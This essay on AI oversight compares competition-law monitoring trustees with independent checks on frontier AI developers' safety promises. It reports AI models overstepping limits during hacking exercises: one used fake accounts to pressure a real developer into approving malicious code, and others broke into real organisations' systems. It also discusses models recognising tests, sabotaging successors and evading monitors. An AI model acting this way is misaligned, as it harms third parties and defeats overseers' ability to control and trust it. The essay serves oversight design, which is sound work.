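Once the European Commission has accepted a remedy, the supermarket chain can't change it without the Commission's agreement, but a frontier developer can usually revise its safety framework when it likes. Much of the framework also depends on the developer's own judgement. If a developer promised to test its models "as appropriate" and ran no tests, it could say it had judged none to be appropriate. Loose wording like this can make even a promised step impossible to check, though it is a bigger problem for promises about conditions and judgements of risk.

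Anthropic's policy changed a lot in a year. The company promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It replaced that policy in February 2026 and had revised the new one four times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company won't commit to following alone. It also sets safety goals for the company, but these are "not hard commitments".

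Anthropic attributes the change to competition, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objects that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about the risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) recounts Amodei's defense of the change as necessary flexibility. GovAI argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice, but that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

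Anthropic also tightened the policy by requiring itself to publish regular risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The new policy is therefore easier to monitor but less demanding. A trustee monitoring the 2025 version would have had to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Under the 2026 version, it could check that a report came out on time but would have less reason to object if the report described a high risk.

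The other two leading developers have changed their frameworks less often:

| Developer | A fairly firm promise | What the developer judges for itself | A recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish regular risk reports | Whether its argument for safety is strong enough | Stopped promising to hold back unsafe models whatever its rivals do (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability | Whether a model has reached that level | Added a second, weaker framework for legal compliance (May 2026) |
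| Google DeepMind | Review the safety case before releasing a model that reaches a "critical capability level" | Whether a model has reached that level, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Extended these reviews to some large internal deployments (September 2025) |

OpenAI's promise was tested on 7 August 2026, when the company paused parts of the development of its Astra model. The headline in X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) was that Astra had crossed the critical threshold for cybersecurity, but the story mentions only "significant progress". If Astra had crossed the threshold, a partial pause might not have been enough to keep the promise, but if it hadn't, OpenAI did more than it had promised. To check the promise, a trustee would have to know exactly where the threshold was and measure the model against it.

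### When the answer straddles the threshold

Developers can try to avoid vague wording by setting precise numbers, as Anthropic has done in its threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. It gives the example of a developer that normally makes a ninefold gain in a year by using three times as much computing power and making its algorithms three times as efficient. At double the speed, the developer would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

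METR tried to measure this speed from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with staff, analysed internal data, and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

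The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Read loosely as a probability, the interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. METR also had to estimate how much of the speedup came from AI, and guessed perhaps 80%. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure about it.

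With results like these, a trustee couldn't honestly report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't. Anthropic had concluded in August that it hadn't, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

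Anthropic uses its threshold for automated research to define the "highly capable" models in its rules on external review. How Anthropic interprets an ambiguous measurement therefore affects when it has to let outsiders review its work.

### Failed tests, and models that recognise a test

The supermarkets' trustee can open a freezer to see whether it is cold, but it is harder to check that an AI model can't do something dangerous. If a model fails to write a working computer virus, it may be incapable of doing so, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or given up too soon. A failure is therefore little evidence that the model is incapable unless the tester made a skilled and thorough attempt to get it to succeed. For example, if a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only failures, while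 a criminal who tries a hundred times will almost certainly succeed.

Tests are also becoming too easy for new models. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it didn't have enough hard tasks. It still judged, partly from a little extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) had ten business days to test the next version, Mythos 5.1, and relied mainly on background information and on evidence from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

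According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning that models did so well that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure.

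Good elicitation isn't enough if a model recognises that it is in a test and behaves better than it would in real use. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know, so even honest answers from the staff would not settle whether it does.

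In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The Institute deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If Anthropic had promised to correct the behaviour, a trustee couldn't have told from the better results alone whether it had succeeded.

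Bad results can be ambiguous too. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during exercises that an outside partner had built. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A model that attacks a company because it believes the company is imaginary might or might not behave well when it knows the company is real. An outsider would need to study the model's reasoning closely to form a view.

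METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested as a reason to suspect that Anthropic's conclusions were overconfident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A trustee can partly remedy this by comparing test results with logs of real use, but some of the most dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in the logs before it does harm.

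### Models change faster than reviews

The two supermarket chains can't complete their merger until the trustee is in place, so a slow appointment delays the companies as well as the monitoring. A frontier developer can carry on without one while the appointment is made. The usual procedure gives a company two weeks just to propose candidates, and a new trustee then has to learn how the developer's systems work.

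Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how quickly a review can fall behind. The dates of the reviews come from METR's *Updates*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in the report | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic published the report | 30 |
| 1 September | METR published its evaluation of a newer model, Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
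| 22 September | METR published its evaluation of another, Opus 5.5 | 69 |
| 20 October | METR reviewed the section on misalignment | 97 |
| 5 November | METR reviewed the section on automated research | 113 |

A trustee already in place and reporting monthly would be faster, but its reports could still come too late to judge a particular model, because developers use models internally before releasing them. By mid-August Anthropic's staff were already using an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, to write software and generate training data. A monitor who arrived shortly before the public release would have missed this internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before public release does not adequately manage AI risk, because they can be dangerous earlier.

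When a developer promises to maintain a condition, how often a trustee checks it matters more than the developer's release schedule. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, to stop people using its models to make biological and chemical weapons. In August it disclosed a gap in this protection that it had missed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. A trustee who tested every product each week with the same set of forbidden requests might have found the gap much sooner. Such checks are easy to automate, so trustees can sometimes keep up with developers.

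Commitments to take a specific step are the least affected by a new model. A trustee can confirm in March that a developer hired its auditor in December, even if the developer has released a new model since.

### Harm that a fine can't undo

Breaking an AI safety commitment can do more harm than breaking a market remedy, and the harm can be harder to reverse. If the supermarket chain lets its stores decay, shoppers in a dozen towns may pay too much for a few years. The Commission can fine the company and perhaps order it to undo the merger. Some harm may remain, since a bankrupt rival rarely comes back, but it is limited, and other companies can enter the market. A thief who copies an AI model's weights keeps them, and if the model then helps someone start a deadly epidemic, no fine can repair the damage, which may far exceed the value of everything the developer owns.

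Some of the harm might also go unnoticed. In its policy, Anthropic considers the possibility that a model sabotages the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. It assumes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, since the company could repair most problems it knew about.

A trustee's report on last month's breach can support a fine, but to prevent a catastrophe, the trustee has to warn earlier, when the evidence is weaker. Suppose delaying a launch by a month would cost a developer $100 million, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the delay would prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of disaster is above one in 10,000. But as with random checks of records, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and nobody can run that many trial launches.

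So no amount of testing can show directly that the risk is low enough. The developer has to argue for that conclusion from what it knows about the model and its safeguards, and the trustee has to judge the argument. This problem mainly affects promises to make sound judgements, but it also raises the standard for weight security, where one lapse could allow someone to steal the weights.

### What METR could say about Anthropic's risk

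Anthropic's August report contains an argument of this kind, and METR's October review shows how far a skilled outsider can get in checking one. METR examined whether Anthropic was right that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in February, but raised its estimate after cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

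*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers didn't have the access that METR's embedded staff received. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

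Anthropic had built its case from eight claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them cause harm without being noticed. It also claimed that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic was more confident about some claims than others, and thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model was misaligned in every situation without anyone knowing.

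METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. This matters because the risk can rise quickly as models become more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model could carry out a catastrophic plan in secret, a 10% chance that it would try to, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these chances are independent, the total risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises tenfold to 1.5%, even if the safeguards and training work as well as before. In practice it might rise further, because a more capable model may also be better at evading the safeguards. METR's agreement in October is therefore weak evidence about the risk from models Anthropic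 will release in 2027.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A trustee could use that last finding even if it never reached a view on the overall risk, because the finding concerns whether a safeguard works.

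It is hard to judge from this review whether Anthropic kept its word. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee that it will. The policy also allows the argument to depend heavily on the limits of a model's capabilities while the risk is merely plausible. Two trustees could therefore agree with everything METR wrote and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met the standard. One could conclude that it had because the capability limits were enough for now, and the other that it hadn't because an argument isn't strong if its methods might miss a higher risk.

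In May, when METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, it had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising its evidence. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests. A trustee could report the miscounted answer as an error, but the overall conclusion was a matter of judgement, on which two competent reviewers might disagree.

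### Why the difference may be smaller than it looks

A trustee can check many safety commitments without judging how dangerous a model is. It can check, for example, whether a developer published its risk report, notified California of an incident within 15 days or ran the tests it had listed. This work is no harder than checking a sale, but it isn't trivial, since outsiders have already accused OpenAI of failing to publish assessments it had promised.

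Competition monitors have also had to make difficult judgements. Barrett had to judge how innovative Microsoft's protocols were, which no test could settle. The phrase "complete and accurate" was about as vague as many in the safety frameworks, but he made it workable by asking whether a programming team could use the documentation. A trustee at an AI developer could do the same with some vague promises. For example, it could judge whether monitoring is "robust" by how often a skilled attacker gets past it.

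An AI model is harder to check than Microsoft's protocol documents were. Barrett could test the documents against servers that already worked, but there is no working example of a safe superhuman model to compare a new one with. A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. And while Barrett could correct a mistake about a protocol in the next round, there might not be time to correct a mistake about a dangerous model.

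AI can also help the people who check it. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million it had flagged, more than any team of human monitors could have read. A trustee would have to use this method carefully, because a model reviewing transcripts from its own family might miss bad behaviour or wrongly judge it acceptable. Anthropic's earlier search, of about 141,000 transcripts, also used AI agents, and it missed a group of transcripts that included a break-in from January 2026. Anthropic found that group in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

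## What would a trustee mandate for an AI developer look like, and would another body do better?

Under the accord, six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026 to assess whether their safety controls "are operating as intended". The accord doesn't specify what the auditors should test, how many failures are acceptable or what happens if they find too many. In merger cases, the European Commission settles most of these questions in the commitments and the mandate before a trustee starts work. A mandate for an AI developer could borrow much of that wording, but some clauses would have to be new. A developer's monitoring of its own AI agents is a good control to try such a mandate on, because this monitoring failed badly at OpenAI in 2026.

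### Rewriting the promise

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to check a company against its own framework. A reviewer can grade the promises as written, which takes little effort but does not clarify vague wording. The company can break each promise into controls that a reviewer marks as present or absent. Or the reviewer can grade the company's processes on a scale from improvised to excellent. The paper's example of controls starts from a promise to keep a model's safety case (the argument that the model is safe) accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting about it after each release.

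A trustee could easily check whether those meetings took place, but a company can hold every meeting and still have an outdated safety case. Where possible, the controls should therefore specify results. For agent monitoring, "operating as intended" could become four commitments, with illustrative numbers:

- The developer logs and monitors at least 99.9% of the computing time that its agents use, including in tests.
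- The monitoring system catches at least 90% of the simulated misbehaviour that the trustee plants.
- An engineer looks at every serious alert within four hours, and stops the agent if nobody can explain the alert within a day.
- The developer doesn't weaken the monitoring or lower these targets without the authority's written agreement.

The last commitment would stop a developer from doing what Facebook did when it replaced the control PwC had criticised. The developer could still strengthen its monitoring at any time, which partly addresses Homewood and colleagues' worry that rigid controls slow a company's response to new risks.

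Homewood and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a company follows its framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. Here the trustee would check compliance. The authority would assess the framework's adequacy when it approved the numbers, and again each year with the trustee's advice.

The trustee also has to plant enough attacks. Suppose it plants 50 and fails the system if it misses ten or more. A system that catches 90% of attacks would fail only about 2% of the time, which is fair to the developer, but one that catches 80% would pass 44% of the time. If the trustee planted 200 attacks and allowed up to 28 misses, the weaker system would pass only about 2% of the time, and the better one would still rarely fail.

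A developer may game any fixed target, as Brundage and colleagues warn about audits in general. For example, it could tune its monitor to catch the attacks that the trustee used last time. The trustee should therefore keep inventing new attacks, and report any serious weakness even when the developer meets every target.

### The mandate in outline

This mandate assumes that the developer has made its promise binding, for example in an agreement with a state attorney general. "Competition practice" in the table means the European Commission's model mandate and commitments, unless an entry names another case.

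| Clause | Terms | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The trustee works for the authority and takes no instructions from the developer | Competition practice |
| Selection | The developer proposes candidates within two weeks; the authority approves one or, after two failed rounds, nominates its own | Competition practice |
| Pay | The developer pays a fixed yearly sum into a fund, from which the authority pays the trustee | New |
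| Team | One lead firm is responsible for the whole report and hires specialists in AI testing, security and compliance | Adapted from the UK's monitoring of Google |
| Basic access | All relevant records, staff and sites | Competition practice |
| Technical access | Live view of the monitoring system, permission to plant attacks, and computing bills | New |
| Refusals | The trustee counts an unjustified refusal of access against the developer | New, from financial auditing |
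| Sampling | The trustee chooses the records and checks that the list is complete | New |
| Reports to the authority | Monthly, with a prompt written warning of any suspected breach | Competition practice |
| Reports to the public | A summary every three months | New for most trustees, though the CMA published similar reports on Google |
| Escalation | The developer has 24 hours to fix a monitoring failure or stop the agents; the authority rules on disputes within three days | New |
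| Remedy | The trustee proposes and the authority orders | Competition practice |
| Emergency pause | The trustee can stop unmonitored agents for up to 72 hours | New |
| Term | Three years without renewal, overlapping with the next trustee for six months | New |

Most of the clauses about who controls the trustee carry over from merger mandates. The new clauses mainly concern evidence and speed. A merger trustee can usually wait a few weeks for the Commission to act, but an AI developer's trustee may not be able to wait that long.

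Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm that could check a safety framework. The four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) score high on everything except knowledge of AI. AI evaluation firms score high on that, but had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the work and subcontract to an evaluation firm. These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements of past performance, and PwC's reports on Facebook are a reason not to rely too much on a big firm's reputation. Most of the work on agent monitoring is technical, so it might be better for the evaluation firm to lead and an accounting firm to check the records.

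They also consider law firms, which are good at interviewing staff and can often protect their findings with legal privilege. A company may want that protection, but it would be a drawback in a trustee because the authority has to be able to read and use the trustee's findings.

Under competition practice, a trustee who finds a breach can only report it and propose a solution. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that this isn't enough for frontier AI. They note that bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to action. As far as they could see, no AI developer had said who outside the company could stop anything. They want a supervisor who can impose an emergency pause on large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents working outside a sealed test environment.

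The pause in this mandate is much narrower because a trustee who could block a launch worth billions of dollars would come under enormous pressure, and a developer would fight hard to get a lenient trustee. A developer would find it hard to object to a trustee who can only stop agents that nobody is monitoring, since it has already promised to monitor them. The mandate follows Rosenbacke and colleagues' suggestion of a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal.

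It should also follow their advice to record each decision not to use a power. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The three-year term is a compromise between keeping the trustee's knowledge of the developer's systems and preventing it from growing too close to the staff. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings of those who do. That would help with closeness, but the trustee could still hope for renewal, so the mandate rules it out.

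### One finding, from discovery to resolution

In its monthly check on 1 March 2027, the trustee compares a developer's computing bills with the developer's agent logs and finds that the agents have used 4% more computing time than the logs account for. The developer had promised to keep this gap within 0.1%.

On Tuesday the developer's contact person blames the gaps on a delay in the logs. The trustee asks to see the group of computers with the largest gap and finds that an engineer disconnected the monitoring system there on 25 January because it was slowing a series of hacking tests. Agents have since completed about 40,000 runs without monitoring. That evening, the trustee sends a written warning to the authority and to the developer's head of security, which starts the 24-hour period.

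By Wednesday evening the developer has reconnected the monitor for most of the tests. It wants to finish the last series without the monitor, because restarting would take a week and a launch is close. The trustee pauses that series, and the developer appeals to the authority.

On Friday the authority hears both sides and orders the developer to keep the tests stopped until the monitoring works. It also orders two permanent changes. No engineer may disconnect the monitor alone, and software must compare the bills with the logs every day.

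The next Thursday, the trustee plants 200 attacks in the repaired system. The monitor misses 17, within the limit of 28, so the authority lets the tests resume.

The trustee still has to find out what the agents did during those five weeks. The agents' transcripts are on the computers' own disks. An AI model screens all 40,000 and flags 60, which the trustee's staff read. In three of these, an agent tried to enter an internal server without permission and failed. Staff also read 300 random transcripts that the model had cleared and find no problems. This makes it unlikely that the model missed problems in more than 1% of the transcripts it cleared, but 1% would still be about 400 runs. The trustee should therefore report that it found no successful attack, rather than that none occurred.

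In April the authority fines the developer and publishes a summary. After three months without another gap, it closes the case in writing.

Under the accord, the same finding would go to a committee of the developer's board, which could wait until after the launch to act. But even under the mandate, the trustee took five weeks to discover the problem. The agents could have done serious damage on the first day, so the mandate should have included the daily comparison from the start.

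### What can an auditor conclude at each level of assurance?

The trustee found the gap because it could see the computing bills. Brundage and colleagues use four levels of assurance to describe how an auditor's access affects what it can conclude. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
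| 1: limited | Usually weeks; tests through an API and a few internal documents | In these tests, the model showed no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Practices that differ from the documents; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; interviews, decision records, samples of logs, and closer study of models | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
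| 3: high | Years; all models, staff and processes, with continuous monitoring | The company has run no large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tests of the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

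A level 1 auditor would have read the monitoring policy and tested a model, and would probably have missed the disconnected monitor. A level 2 auditor might have found the problem if its sample included the affected computers. A level 3 auditor would have compared all the computing time with the logs, as the trustee did. If the developer had also falsified the bills, only a level 4 auditor would have had a good chance of discovering the problem.

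The mandate therefore asks for a level 2 audit with one important feature of level 3. This seems sensible, because a trustee checking one promise doesn't need deep access to everything. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

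Cost isn't a good reason to stop at level 1. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $5 million annual audit would cost 0.01% of revenue. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle.

Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, and the trustee's mandate should include the same rule. If an auditor approves a monitoring system in March and the developer replaces it in April, the approval should lapse automatically.

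Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so their field would benefit if developers accepted the paper's recommendations. But the levels make it harder for evaluators to oversell their work, because a client can see what a cheap audit leaves out.

### How does a trustee compare with its rivals?

| Body | Principal | Access | Continuity | Expertise | Power |
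|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring trustee | Authority | Whatever the mandate guarantees | Years | Depends on the team | Reports breaches; narrow pause |
| Compliance review | Usually the developer | The developer decides | Often once a year | Mixed, with subcontractors | Recommends |
| Graded frontier AI audit | Usually the developer; sometimes reports to a regulator too | Grows with the level | Weeks to continuous | Strong in AI, in principle | Publishes conclusions |
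| Internal audit | Developer's management or board | Potentially very wide | Permanent | Knows the company best | Whatever the board gives it |
| Resident government examiner | Government | Set by law | Permanent | Depends on hiring | Can lead to binding orders |
| Public judging body | Its own independent members | Answers from developers | Every six months | Governance rather than AI testing | Publicity |

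**Compliance reviews** are the closest to what the accord requires. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission them. In the simplest version that Homewood and colleagues suggest, an accounting firm reads high-level documents whenever the company asks, and the company announces that a review took place. In the fullest version, the reviewers also examine technical systems every year, and the company delays some launches if it fails in key areas. But the company could decide which of the reviewers' findings to accept before it delays anything. A trustee could use almost all the same methods, but the developer wouldn't make the final decision about which findings to accept.

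**Internal audit** can begin immediately and costs less, and the developer's staff may know where the problems are. Homewood and colleagues recommend an internal review before the external one, so that outsiders don't spend expensive time on faults the company could have found itself. Brundage and colleagues don't think internal auditors are independent enough to reassure outsiders on their own. Staff may also lack the power to act on what they notice, as happened at OpenAI.

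Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their company isn't doing any banned research. A trustee could ask for similar statements about agent monitoring. An engineer who wouldn't volunteer a complaint might still refuse to sign a false statement, and if employees did sign one, the authority would know whom to question.

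**Resident examiners** work for the government inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Charnock and colleagues note that each plant has at least two. An examiner who is there every day can notice small changes that a visitor would miss. Two people wouldn't be enough for a frontier AI developer, because it may rebuild its testing systems several times a year, while a power plant keeps much the same equipment for decades.

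**A public judging body** would question developers but wouldn't inspect their models. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose one with five to seven members, which would ask questions such as who can stop a dangerous project. A satisfactory answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that the company had used or tested or an admission that it hadn't. The body would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers.

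Such a body couldn't have discovered that an engineer had disconnected the monitor, but it could have shown in advance that nobody had clear authority to stop the hacking tests. That is also useful to know and would cost much less to find out. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if developers must keep better records. The proposal would work best alongside a trustee, because a developer could give the body a convincing but false answer.

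### A private trustee or a government examiner?

The best argument for a trustee is that nobody has to create a regulator first. An attorney general who reached a settlement with a developer in January could have a trustee at work by spring. The two sides could also write the mandate around that company's promises, while a general law would have to cover Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, which have different businesses and risks. The trustee's job also ends when the promise does, whereas government agencies tend to outlast the problems they were set up to solve.

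A trustee can also hire people a government would struggle to attract, because frontier developers pay experienced engineers far more than most civil servants earn. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and agility.

The case for a government assessor is stronger than it would be in most industries because the United States has only about five leading developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Appointing a separate trustee for each would mean five searches, five conflict checks and five negotiations over access. A single office with a legal right to enter all five companies could skip most of that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models from several of them, so the office wouldn't have to start from nothing.

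One office would also use scarce experts better. Suppose each developer normally needs eight examiners but 20 after a serious incident. Five separate trustees, each prepared for an incident, would need 100 people. A single office that expected no more than one serious incident at a time could manage with 52, which is eight for each developer plus 12 to send wherever they were needed.

A government assessor doesn't depend on a developer for its next contract, but it may still be lenient, as the case of Credit Suisse shows. Rosenbacke and colleagues also note that the US aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, before two crashes killed 346 people. A government may also want a developer's models for its military, or want the developer to stay ahead of China. Its officials could then press the examiners to approve a model quickly.

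A trustee would offer less protection from such pressure than it seems to, because it also reports to a government authority. An authority that didn't want to hear about a problem could ignore a good report from a private firm as easily as one from a civil servant. Publishing a summary every quarter would help in both cases.

For promises that developers have already made, a trustee looks like the better choice in 2027, because Congress is unlikely to create and staff an effective inspectorate that soon. In the long run, resident government examiners would probably be better at watching model weights and internal agents, which need constant attention at every leading developer. Trustees could also come first and government examiners later. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks had agreed to let their clearing house examine and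 even expel them, and statutory supervision later replaced this arrangement. Private firms could continue to provide specialists to the government's examiners, as Neil Barrett's successors did for the European Commission in the Microsoft case.

### Could one trustee serve several developers?

A private trustee that worked for all five developers would have some of the advantages of a single government office. It could move experts between developers, apply the same tests to each and recognise a problem at one that it had already seen at another.

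A shared trustee could also check the claims developers make about competitors to justify taking more risk. Homewood and colleagues note that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. If a developer wanted to relax a safeguard because a rival had released a similar model without it, the trustee could tell the authority whether the rival really lacks that safeguard, without telling either company how the other's systems work.

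The main risks are leaks and shared mistakes. To limit leaks, separate teams could work at each developer, with a small central group that saw only their findings. If the trustee's favourite test missed a problem, that problem could go unnoticed at all five companies. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors for this reason. A second firm could also repeat some of the trustee's tests using its own methods.

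Sharing a trustee would be most valuable if the developers promised to slow down together. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

Suppose a developer gains B if everyone slows down and loses L if it slows down while at least one rival secretly carries on. If c is its confidence that all its rivals are complying, slowing down is worthwhile on average when

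c × B > (1 − c) × L, or c > L / (B + L)

If the loss would be four times as large as the gain, the developer needs to be more than 80% confident that all its rivals are keeping the agreement. With four rivals acting independently, it has to be about 95% sure of each, since 0.95^4 is 81%, while 0.9^4 is only 66%. A trustee inside all five companies could provide that confidence by reporting every month that each had kept the agreement. Separate trustees could too, but the developers would then have to trust five firms that might apply different standards.

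This calculation works for developers that want to slow down but are afraid to do it alone. If a developer would rather cheat while the others slow down, more information won't change its mind, and deterring it would require a penalty.

The promise would also have to be easy to measure. A trustee couldn't reliably check a promise to improve models half as fast, given how imprecise METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup was, but it could check a promise not to start any training run above a certain size before a certain date. To do so, it would compare computing bills with a list of approved runs.

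A limit on large runs would still allow progress by other means. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Nobody can reliably find every experiment that small worldwide. Finding them is easier inside a company that has agreed to inspections, where a trustee can read the code and the records of experiments. Scher suggests that an AI model could do much of this reading and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. He warns that inspectors would need to know that the model had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

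Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that limits on training should take effect only when a set number of developers have signed, as many treaties do. Early signers then wouldn't be bound before others joined, but they would still face competition from companies that never sign. A trustee for five American developers couldn't inspect DeepSeek or Moonshot AI in China, and the five might abandon the agreement if Chinese models began to catch up.

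Competition law is also an obstacle. Agreements between rivals to hold back new products generally risk breaching it, and the EU's treaty specifically mentions agreements to limit technical development. The developers would probably want an exemption, or at least some assurance that nobody would prosecute them. A competition authority could offer that assurance if they accepted a shared trustee, who would check that they were slowing down only as far as they had agreed and weren't using the meetings to fix prices. Monitoring trustees have traditionally done this kind of checking for competition authorities.
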